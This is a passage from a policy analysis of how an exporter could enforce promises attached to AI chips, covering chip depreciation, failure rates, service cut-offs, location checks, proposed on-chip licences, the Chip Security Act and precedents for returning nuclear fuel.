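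Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks the assumed lives are much too long. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that software updates had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that demand for running finished models (inference) would keep older chips busy. It also argued that buyers in China would keep getting older American chips on the black market despite government bans. This last argument should worry an exporter, since it implies that the chips hold their value partly because the customers it most wants to exclude will pay for them.

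Fortune (2026) reports a calculation that supports Burry's argument, in which an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. The calculation includes the chip's purchase price and the cost of capital as well as its running costs. A partner deciding whether to keep a chip switched on has already paid for it and needs to consider only the running costs. At the $70 per megawatt-hour assumed for the fuel partner, a 700-watt chip uses about $430 of electricity a year. Even if cooling and the rest of the server tripled that, the cost would still be a small fraction of what the chip can earn.

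In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology lawyer at Princeton, argued that the market for older chips was too weak to support lives of five or six years. He noted that the hourly rental price of an H100 had fallen from more than $8 to $2.10, and that an A100 rented for $1.35. He concluded that rents covered little more than operating costs. He also expected much more efficient new chips to push the H100 out of data centres that were short of electricity.

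The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some extended them to 2028. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in the market. It also acknowledged that a wave of new chips during 2026 could ease the shortage. Still, the increase shows that an older chip's earning power can rise when new chips are scarce.

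At $2.35 an hour, the chip partner's 100,000 chips would bring in about $2.1 billion a year if it rented them all out around the clock. At $1.70 they would bring in $1.5 billion. In the running case a breach is worth $2 billion to the partner, so losing the chips for a year at the higher rate would roughly cancel the gain. Over three years at that rate, the partner would lose about $6 billion, before subtracting running costs. The threat of recall would then deter the partner if it thought the chance of losing the chips was above one in three. At the 5 per cent chance worked out earlier, the expected loss is only $0.3 billion.

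Resale prices fall much further than rents. Cao and colleagues tracked second-hand prices on eBay. A V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for $60 in March 2026, and an A100 that cost $12,000 in 2020 sold for $1,900. They fitted the prices with the curve

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × e^(−(*t*/τ)^β),

where *P*₀ is the launch price, *t* is the age in months, τ sets the timescale and β sets the shape. For both chips β is well above 1 (2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100), which means that the price holds up at first and then drops quickly. At five years old, the curves put the V100 at about 18 per cent of its launch price and the A100 at about 42 per cent. Each curve rests on few data points, and the data begin only three or four years after launch.

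A $60 Nvidia V100 chip can still do useful work. A cluster of 128 V100s ran Llama 70B, a mid-sized language model too large for any one of them, at about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) a second. An eight-GPU system built on Nvidia's much newer B200 reached 37,000 tokens a second but cost $600,000, compared with about $22,000 for the whole V100 cluster. The V100s also used far more electricity per token.

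The V100 is cheap because buyers can get something better. A partner under a supply cut-off may not have that option, and its old chips would then be worth more to it than their market price. If the exporter demanded them back and offered that price, the partner would lose computing power that it could not replace with the money.

### How long a chip stays useful at the frontier

Training a model that competes with the world's best is much more demanding. Epoch AI, a research institute, has measured how long chip designs stay in use for this kind of training. It counts from the date a design goes on sale to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranks among the ten largest at the time, measured by the computing power used in training. It leaves out designs that trained such a model in the past seven months, since developers may use them again. For the five remaining designs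 from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Including seven older designs lowers the median to 2.7 years.

The median of 3.9 years is counted from a chip's release, so a partner that receives chips two years after they go on sale has about two years left by that measure. The developers in the data could buy newer chips at any time. A country that could not might train on old chips for longer than 3.9 years, but its models would fall behind.

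The number of chips matters as much as the design. In September 2024, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's records, was xAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s. The computing power of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months. On that trend, the largest site would have had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s by September 2026, eleven times what the chip partner would have with all its chips in one building.

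### The chip partner's position after one, three and five years

Two formulas cover most of this. If the partner starts with *N* chips and a share *f* of them fails for good each year, the number still working after *t* years is

*N* × (1 − *f*)^*t*.

If the world's stock of AI computing power is *W* at the start and doubles every *D* months, the partner's share of it is

*N* × (1 − *f*)^*t* / (*W* × 2^(12*t*/*D*)).

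The formulas treat each of the partner's chips as one H100 and assume that *f* stays constant, although failures may become more common as chips age.

For *W*, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The best available figure for *D* is for new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, chips sold in the past year make up about three-fifths of the total, so the total soon grows at nearly the same rate.

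The table uses three failure rates: 1.7 per cent for Titan's best-cooled GPUs, 9 per cent from Shilov's extrapolation, and the 30 per cent assumed in *GATE*. The last row uses an assumed doubling time of 18 months instead of nine.

| | Start | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips, *f* = 1.7% | 100,000 | 98,300 | 95,000 | 91,800 |
| Working chips, *f* = 9% | 100,000 | 91,000 | 75,400 | 62,400 |
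| Working chips, *f* = 30% | 100,000 | 70,000 | 34,300 | 16,800 |
| World stock, *D* = 9 | 15 million | 38 million | 240 million | 1.5 billion |
| Share of world, *f* = 1.7% | 0.67% | 0.26% | 0.040% | 0.006% |
| Share of world, *f* = 9% | 0.67% | 0.24% | 0.031% | 0.004% |
| Share of world, *f* = 30% | 0.67% | 0.19% | 0.014% | 0.001% |
| Share of world, *f* = 9%, *D* = 18 | 0.67% | 0.38% | 0.13% | 0.041% |

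Chip failures hardly affect the partner's relative position. Over three years, a failure rate of 9 per cent a year removes a quarter of its chips, while growth elsewhere cuts its share sixteenfold. Part of that fall would happen even if deliveries continued, because 50,000 chips a year is a small order in a market this large.

The five-year figures are the least reliable. The Decoder reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts of power. At the same efficiency, 1.5 billion would need about 1,000 gigawatts, as much as a thousand of the fuel partner's reactors produce. Newer chips do more work per watt, but growth could easily slow before then. Epoch AI notes that additions grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed markedly once. It also sees some signs of another slowdown, though they are not yet statistically significant. If the doubling time were 18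 months, the partner's share after five years would be ten times the five-year figure given here, but still only a sixteenth of what it was at the start.

### Which measure fits which use

For an exporter worried about frontier training, the relevant measures are the partner's share of the world's AI computing power and the age of its chip designs. A supply cut-off takes effect quickly because that share halves about every eight or nine months, even while the old chips still run. A recall adds little after a few years, since by then the partner can no longer compete in frontier training.

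The number of working chips and the cost of operating them matter most for running existing models. A partner that has downloaded a model can keep using it without the developer's help, and the V100 experiment suggests that even eight-year-old chips can serve a mid-sized model. The chips become less useful for this only if users come to expect larger models that old hardware runs too slowly. Rental prices are a useful guide to the chips' value for running models because they reflect what customers will pay for that use today.

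Surveillance is closer to a fixed task, because the computing power needed to match faces from a given number of cameras does not depend on what other countries install. Suppose the partner needs 50,000 of its chips for this. After a cut-off, it would have enough for more than seven years at a failure rate of 9 per cent and for almost two years at 30 per cent, compared with at most three years for the fuel partner.

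How fast chips lose military value depends on the use. Sorting images from a fixed number of drones is like surveillance, so the right test is how many chips still work. Cyber operations against a rival that keeps upgrading its models are closer to frontier training, because the partner's old chips have to compete with the rival's new ones.

When installed chips lose value slowly, a recall is worth more and the buyer can more easily withstand a cut-off of new deliveries. An exporter worried that its chips will be used for surveillance or repression therefore has good reason to want a recall right, while one worried about a rival frontier model can expect more from stopping deliveries.

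If a dispute over returning the chips lasted two years, 83 to 97 per cent of them would still work at the end, but the partner's share of world computing power would have fallen by a factor of six to eight. A recall that late would still shut down most of a surveillance system but would have little effect on frontier training.

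## What stops working when servicing, spare parts and software are withdrawn

An exporter can make its chips less useful to a partner without recalling them. Data centre operators keep buying spare parts, software and expert help, and the exporter can order its own companies to stop selling these.

### What a data centre takes from its suppliers

The eight GPUs in a typical AI server share one large circuit board, and the server also contains ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Several layers of software make the GPUs usable. Firmware is low-level code that runs on the hardware. A driver lets the server's operating system control the GPU. Programming libraries, especially those in Nvidia's CUDA platform, provide ready-made routines that most AI software relies on.

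| What the supplier provides | Effect of losing it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement GPUs and boards | Slow loss of capacity | Each failure removes a chip that the partner cannot replace |
| Switches, cables and optical parts | Slow, with local stoppages | A failed switch can disconnect a group of servers, but several makers sell substitutes |
| Pumps, fans and coolant | Slow, with local stoppages | A rack without cooling must shut down within minutes, but most parts are standard |
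| Firmware updates | Bars new fixes | The installed version keeps running |
| Drivers and libraries | Bars new features, then slow decline | Newer models and operating systems eventually need newer versions |
| Paid software licences | Can stop work when the licence expires | Some products check for a valid licence |
| Services on the supplier's own computers | Stops at once | The supplier can close the account |
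| Field engineers | Slow loss of capacity | Faults take longer to find, and local staff make more mistakes |

Withdrawing servicing, spare parts and software stops very little work immediately. Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines, checks for a licence and runs slowly without one, but most large training and inference jobs do not need it. Nvidia gives away CUDA and its standard drivers, and the copies a partner has already installed work without Nvidia's help.

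Losing software updates matters more after a year or two. Developers write new models for recent libraries, which often require recent drivers, so a partner could keep running its existing models for a long time but would have trouble adopting new ones. An operator that cannot get security fixes also has to run machines with publicly known flaws.

A country that imports nuclear fuel is more vulnerable to losing technical help than one that imports AI chips. A nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down if its safety equipment lacks approved spare parts, whereas a data centre can keep running with broken servers in half its racks.

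### The legal basis for refusing service

American companies can lawfully stop servicing a customer for commercial reasons, subject to their contracts. General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, can oblige them to stop. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use, transport or "otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur. No licence exception overrides the prohibition.

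The prohibition applies to the item itself, so BIS does not need to issue an order against each owner. If a smuggler takes an H100 to China, Nvidia may not repair it for the smuggler's customer or any later buyer without BIS's permission. In May 2025 BIS relied on the same prohibition when it warned companies that merely using certain Huawei AI chips could break the law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the required licence.

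General Prohibition Ten does not apply to chips that the partner obtained and used lawfully. Section 740.10 lets exporters send one-for-one replacement parts for lawfully exported equipment without an individual licence, subject to conditions. To stop those shipments, BIS would have to suspend the exception for the partner country or impose a new licence requirement.

The difference matters in the running case, where the chip partner rents computing power to an excluded company. If the partner's licences forbade this, the rental is probably a violation connected with those chips, and suppliers that know about it must stop servicing them. If the chips were exported licence-free and the partner promised not to rent to such companies only in an agreement between governments, the rental may not violate the EAR. A negotiator who wants a breach to end servicing automatically should therefore put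 the promise in the licence conditions.

The prohibition applies to "you", meaning anyone, anywhere. In practice it constrains Nvidia, Dell and other companies with much to lose in the United States far more than a repair shop in Shenzhen.

### Russia after Nvidia left

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. It kept its Russian office open until October, when it ended all activity in the country and offered to relocate its staff.

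The chips already in Russia kept working. In July 2023 Sber, the state-controlled bank, published a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model's documentation lists about 45 days of training on 512 V100s and about 20 days on 200 A100s. It gives no dates, so some of this training may have happened before Nvidia left.

Russian buyers also obtained new machines through intermediaries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. If each server held eight AI chips, the shipments would have included nearly 8,900 chips, which could also be used as spares.

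Russia is weak evidence of how fast a cluster deteriorates without support, because its operators have not published failure records and new hardware would have hidden some of the decline. But losing Nvidia's support did not quickly end large-scale training there.

### Repairing restricted chips in China

Nvidia cannot legally repair restricted chips such as the A100 and H100 in China, so independent workshops do it instead. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies were repairing these chips, many of which had presumably entered the country illegally.

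One company in Shenzhen told Reuters that it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had built a test room for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip for work such as testing software, diagnosing memory faults and replacing broken parts. Another repaired up to 200 a month for about a tenth of the chip's original price. Nvidia replied that using restricted products without its approved support was unworkable both technically and economically. The number of repairs suggests that Nvidia was exaggerating, though the figures come from the companies themselves.

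Two such workshops could attempt to repair 8,400 chips a year, almost all of the 9,000 that the chip partner would lose in the first year at a failure rate of 9 per cent. Even at $2,800 per chip, repairs would cost about $25 million, a little over 1 per cent of what the partner's chips could earn in rent. However, some chips would be beyond repair, and a country without China's electronics industry could not build such workshops quickly.

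### Forty days without new chip-design software

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens dominate the market for chip-design software. On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply this software to China. Synopsys and Siemens received similar instructions within about a week, and Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders. BIS lifted the requirement on 2 July, 40 days after the letter to Cadence. It did so as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to review exports of rare earths and other controlled goods.

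Chip design software should be more vulnerable to a cut-off than GPUs, because its makers usually license it for fixed periods and customers depend on frequent updates. During the forty-day cut-off, customers with unexpired licences could generally keep using their installed copies, but they lost support and could not make new purchases. Some looked to Chinese suppliers. The cut-off was too short to show what would have happened as licences ran out.

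The American suppliers lost business as well. China provided roughly 12 per cent of Cadence's revenue in 2024 and 16 per cent of Synopsys's. In September 2025 Synopsys said the restrictions were partly responsible for a disappointing quarter because they had disrupted the start of new designs in China.

A software cut-off is quick to impose and reverse, which makes it useful in bargaining. But this episode may have taught customers that the United States will withhold software over trade disputes unrelated to their conduct. In the deterrence test, the episode raised *q*, the chance that a compliant partner loses its supply.

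Congress has also considered withdrawing service from the machines that make chips. One proposal, the Match Act, would have barred companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from maintaining restricted machines already in China. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported in early December 2026 that negotiators had softened this to a requirement for American permission. That requirement would let Washington decide later whether to allow servicing, which a ban would not.

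### How many complete racks would remain

Suppose the chip partner loses all outside help and can replace a broken GPU only by taking one from another machine. Its 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight, four servers to a rack, which makes 3,125 racks. If technicians can move single GPUs between servers, the number of complete racks after *t* years is

3,125 × (1 − *f*)^*t*,

where *f* is the annual failure rate, estimated earlier at about 2 to 9 per cent.

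Moving a single GPU requires skill, the right tools and a supply of small parts. A less capable operator might be able to exchange only whole eight-GPU boards. A board with one dead GPU could then no longer be used in a complete rack, and the exponent would be 8*t*. If the operator could not move parts at all, the rack would be complete only while all 32 GPUs survived, and the exponent would be 32*t*. The table shows the number of complete racks left after three years.

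| Annual failure rate | Moves single GPUs | Moves whole boards only | Moves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,941 | 1,924 | 449 |
| 9% | 2,354 | 325 | Fewer than 1 |
| 30% | 1,071 | Fewer than 1 | None |

The technicians' skill matters more than where the failure rate falls within its likely range. At a 9 per cent failure rate, an operator that can move single GPUs keeps at least three-quarters of its racks, while one limited to whole boards keeps about a tenth. The last two columns are somewhat pessimistic because they treat failures as independent. Real failures cluster in hot spots and bad batches, which leaves more boards untouched. A server with seven working GPUs can also run many models, although it is awkward to use in a large training job.

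Optical links may run short before GPUs do. If 15 per cent of the links failed each year (an invented figure) and the partner could not buy replacements elsewhere, it could equip only about 1,920 racks after three years, however many GPUs it had left.

At the $2.35 hourly rent used earlier, the chips would earn about $2.1 billion a year. If the partner moves single GPUs, failures over three years would cost it about $0.2 billion in rent at a failure rate of 2 per cent a year and $0.8 billion at 9 per cent. Neither loss would deter a breach worth $2 billion, even if withdrawal of service were certain. At 30 per cent the loss rises to $2.3 billion, and the threat would work only if the partner thought withdrawal was more than about 85 per cent likely. Withdrawing service therefore adds to the pressure of a supply cut-off but is seldom enough on its own.

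### What location checks can do

The exporter would have a stronger hold over installed chips if it could locate or stop them remotely. Companies already sell technology for locating chips, but technology for stopping them exists mainly in research proposals.

In one kind of location check, a chip exchanges a signed message with a trusted server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

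distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2.

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away from it. Using several servers narrows the area further, and can identify the country or region but not the building. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relayed a report that Alphabet already used a similar method to track its own AI chips across its data centres.

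Nvidia's product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which sends data about the GPUs to a service that Nvidia runs. The program cannot change anything on the chip. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, cryptographic checks also confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

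On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use the tool for BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the chip partner owns. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers that refuse. The obvious penalty would be to refuse them future chips, so Nvidia would be using the supply cut-off to enforce the requirement.

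Location checks would help catch a partner that passes its chips to another country. If they raised the chance of discovery in the earlier invented example from 0.5 to 0.9, the partner's risk of a cut-off would rise from 20 to 36 per cent. But in the running case the partner keeps its chips at home, where the licence allows them to be, and rents them to a forbidden customer, so even perfect location checks would not detect the breach.

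### Renewable licences on the chip

A renewable on-chip licence would work more like a supply of fuel. It would permit the chip to run for a set period or amount of computation. Before it ran out, the exporter or another authority would issue a new one, whose digital signature the chip would verify. Without a renewal, the chip would slow down or stop. The exporter could therefore restrict chips it had already delivered without recovering them.

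*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways to measure and limit computation on a chip. Researcher James Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. The cheapest option adapts performance counters already in the H100. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined adversary, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging.

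None of these is a finished product that an exporter could rely on. Ansari considers on-chip metering technically plausible but says it has no working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development plus four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. A negotiator in 2026 can't count on such a licence for the chip partner's existing 100,000 chips, and many of those would probably be obsolete before the first licensed chips arrived.

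| Function | Position in late 2026 | Effect on a partner that breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reports identity and location | Shipped as Fleet Intelligence | Better detection of chips that have moved |
| Location check by signal timing | Technically close, but not a general legal requirement | Better detection of chips that have moved |
| Performance counters | Present in the H100, though not built for enforcement | Some evidence of how the chips are used, if the operator cooperates |
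| Tamper-resistant metering | Research proposal | Reliable evidence of large training jobs |
| Renewable operating licence | Research proposal for AI chips | Chips slow down or stop |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes adding geolocation to chip firmware as a "tame" technical problem, one with a clear definition of success, and enforcing export controls as a "wicked" one. The distinction fits location checks well, since a government that learns that chips have moved must still decide whether to punish an ally or a large customer.

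### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on covered chips. The original Senate bill, introduced in 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version by 42 votes to none (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026).

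Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, later gave a different account of Nvidia's views. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

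The fullest public text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that leave the United States. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chips have been diverted to countries under an American arms embargo or others that the department names. Signal-based location checks would qualify, but so would regular on-site inventories or attestations from an American company that keeps control of the chips. The department could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

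Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). But it does not forbid switch-off mechanisms, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The department must also assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, and could require them up to two years after that.

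By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reported that the last lawmaker the sponsors needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the June deadlines and becomes law in December, the location rule will be due by December 2027, and any requirement for stronger mechanisms could come as late as December 2030.

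Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The bill would go further than the Chip Security Act, which would only let the government know where chips are, and could give the government a power over installed chips comparable to recall.

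### Nvidia's objections to remote switch-off

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025). He argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His main precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust. Reber accepted monitoring software if the customer knows about it and consents. He compared a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

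Part of this argument concerns secret backdoors, which an export agreement does not need. A partner could know about an operating licence, inspect the design and accept its terms before buying. Reber also listed medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of Nvidia's GPUs, but a rule could be limited to data-centre chips, as the Chip Security Act is. The contrast between optional software and compulsory controls has become less clear since Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence a condition for foreign neoclouds, although that tool cannot stop a chip.

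The objection that licensing creates a single point of failure is harder to answer. Whoever controls the signing keys for an operating licence could stop every chip that depends on them. An intruder who stole the keys, or a fault in the renewal service, could do the same to partners that had kept their promises. Ordinary chip failures do not disable 100,000 chips in one day. Designers could reduce the danger with long renewal periods, reduced speed instead of a full stop, and several independent key-holders, but each would also make the sanction slower or harder to use.

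Buyers have already reacted to the mere suspicion of such a switch. In the summer of 2025, after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia denied that any existed. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. China was also promoting its own chipmakers, so security fears may have been only part of the motive, and a friendly government might react less strongly.

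Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on FlexHEGs, take these fears seriously although they favour the technology. They warn that if one bloc designs the guarantee processor for another's chips, deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism might let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest that rival states design the system jointly, or that each chip carry two security processors, one from each side, whose outputs must match. They expect the duplication to be affordable if it raises the overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Random inspection would help too. If someone has tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examine one device in every 1,000, the chance of catching at least one is

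1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Such safeguards suit an agreement between rivals better than a sanction by an exporter, because the more control a partner has over the licence, the harder it is for the exporter to use it alone.

### The gain in enforceability against the cost

On the earlier invented odds, the partner ran a 5 per cent risk of losing its chips to a recall. Suppose the supplier withdraws a licence instead of requiring the chips to be physically returned, and that this works nine times in ten. With the same chances of discovery and action, the risk rises to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Losing the chips for three years would cost the partner about $6 billion, so its expected loss is $1.1 billion, still below the $2 billion gain.

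A licence that expires by default could also make the exporter more likely to act, because it would only have to let the licence lapse to punish a breach. If that raised the chance of action to 0.6, and better evidence of how the partner uses the chips raised the chance of discovery to 0.9, the risk would reach about 49 per cent and the expected loss $2.9 billion. On these figures, the threat would work. Without the better evidence, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion, which is too small for the threat to work.

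These sums assume that an honest partner never loses its chips. If the chance of a wrongful shutdown over the same three years, *q*, is 10 per cent, the extra risk from a breach falls to 39 per cent and the expected penalty to $2.3 billion, which is still enough to deter cheating. If *q* is 20 per cent, the expected penalty falls to $1.7 billion and the partner gains by cheating. The 40-day software cut-off gives countries reason to assume that *q* is above zero.

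The same risk lowers the price a buyer will pay. At a 2 per cent annual chance of losing a year's use, the expected cost to the chip partner is about $41 million a year, small enough for the exporter to offset with a discount. At 20 per cent it is about $410 million, a fifth of the chips' annual rental income, and a government that planned to run its hospitals or armed forces on the chips would probably not buy them, however large the discount.

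## Whether delivered chips or fuel can be physically taken back

Withdrawing service leaves most installed chips running, and a remote switch-off is years away. An exporter that wants its chips to stop working soon would have to remove them from the partner's data centres. No government is known to have tried this on any scale, but governments have recovered nuclear material from other countries for decades.

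### The American right of return

There is no public record of the United States using its right of return over nuclear exports, probably because nothing has triggered it. Congress made the right a standard term of cooperation agreements in 1978. It applies if a partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, and no partner bound by it appears to have done either. India came closest, but its first test, in 1974, preceded the law, and its 1998 tests came five years after its old cooperation agreement with the United States had expired.

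The United States also left behind spent fuel that India wanted removed. It had cut off fuel to the Tarapur plant but neither took back the spent fuel nor let India reprocess it, according to India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo*. In India Environment Portal's *India should have right to reprocess spent fuel*, an Indian official complained that the country had accumulated a large volume of spent fuel it could not reprocess or send back. Spent fuel is expensive to store and politically unwelcome, and the United States has no permanent repository even for its own.

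Under the nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and India negotiated in 2007, either party may demand its goods back for any reason once it has given notice of termination and ceased cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. This right is broader than US law requires. The exporter must make the demand before the termination takes effect, one year after the notice, or it loses the right. It must also pay the fair market value of the goods and the cost of removing them before they leave the country.

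American officials told Congress that they could give notice and stop cooperating on the same day, and that the right of return covered fresh fuel. Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball (2008), in *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions*, doubted that India read the agreement the same way. Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, said that after a nuclear test the president would have the right "to ask for return" of the fuel, according to Rediff. The statute uses the word "require", which is stronger than "ask" but probably less realistic.

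### Removals that hosts agreed to

Suppliers have nonetheless taken back large amounts of nuclear material, mostly fuel for research reactors. These are small reactors that produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes instead of electricity. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235 and can be used in a bomb. The United States began a programme in 1996 to take back the spent fuel it had supplied, and has recovered more than a tonne of highly enriched uranium. It charges rich countries a fee and pays the costs of poorer ones. A parallel programme, begun in 2002 and funded largely by the United States, has returned more than two tonnes of Soviet- and Russian-supplied material to Russia from over a dozen countries.

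Reactor operators cooperated because the programmes removed their dangerous waste and often helped them convert to low-enriched fuel. In other removals, the host government agreed in return for money or sanctions relief, or to keep the goodwill of a protecting state.

| Removal | Material | Time taken | Why the host agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | About 600 kg of highly enriched uranium | About six weeks of packing, then three American military transport aircraft | Payment and aid |
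| Serbia, 2002 | 48 kg of unused highly enriched fuel | One flight to Russia | $5 million from an American charity towards dealing with its spent fuel |
| Serbia, 2010 | About 2.5 tonnes of spent fuel | Left eight years after the unused fuel | Foreign help with hazardous waste |
| Iran, 2015 | About 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Five and a half months after the nuclear deal | Sanctions relief, and natural uranium in exchange |
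| Taiwan, research reactor | About 2,000 spent rods in storage in 1986 | Five years of talks before a written plan | Dependence on the United States |
| Taiwan, 2018–2021 | About 1,740 unused fuel assemblies | Under three years | It had abandoned the reactor they were for |

Iran's shipment is the closest of these to a recall in a serious dispute. Under the July 2015 deal, Iran could keep only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and on 28 December a ship carried the surplus to Russia. The other parties to the deal lifted their main nuclear sanctions less than three weeks later. Iran valued sanctions relief more than the uranium, and the exchange was fast because the sanctions remained until the uranium had gone.

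Taiwan resisted for far longer, although it depended on Washington for its security. American officials worried that Taiwan might use the plutonium in the research reactor's spent fuel for a bomb. The two sides began studying the fuel's removal in 1977, and in 1978 Taiwan agreed to pay for transporting 470 fuel elements. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* lists a June 1982 memorandum as Taiwan's first written agreement to a work plan.

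In March 1986 about 2,000 spent fuel rods from the Taiwan Research Reactor were still in storage, and the reactor was discharging another 180 a year. Negroponte (1986), in the State Department memorandum *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, estimated that the whole project would probably cost around $100 million and thought talks on sharing the remaining costs could be difficult. Officials were still drafting an agreement on a second phase in January 1988, judging by a document title in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014). By March 1988, an informant had told Washington about a secret plant that could have produced plutonium. Under American pressure, Taiwan stopped building the plant and shut down a reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, concludes that Taiwan tried hard to resist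 American demands even though it was a dependent ally.

Iraq had no real choice when the UN Security Council ordered it to surrender its weapons-usable nuclear material after its defeat in 1991. The IAEA arranged the removal, and the last of the irradiated fuel left in February 1994, nearly three years after the order, even though inspectors had powers that no trade agreement would give them.

### Why used fuel is slow to move

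Unused fuel is easy to transport because uranium is only weakly radioactive before it goes into a reactor. When Taiwan's state power company sent back its first 80 unused fuel bundles in 2018, eight cargo vehicles took them to the port, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taipower allegedly starts shipping nuclear fuel rods back to U.S* (2018). Those bundles held about 14 tonnes of uranium, so at the same ratio the fuel partner's two spare reloads, 54 tonnes in all, would need about 30 truckloads.

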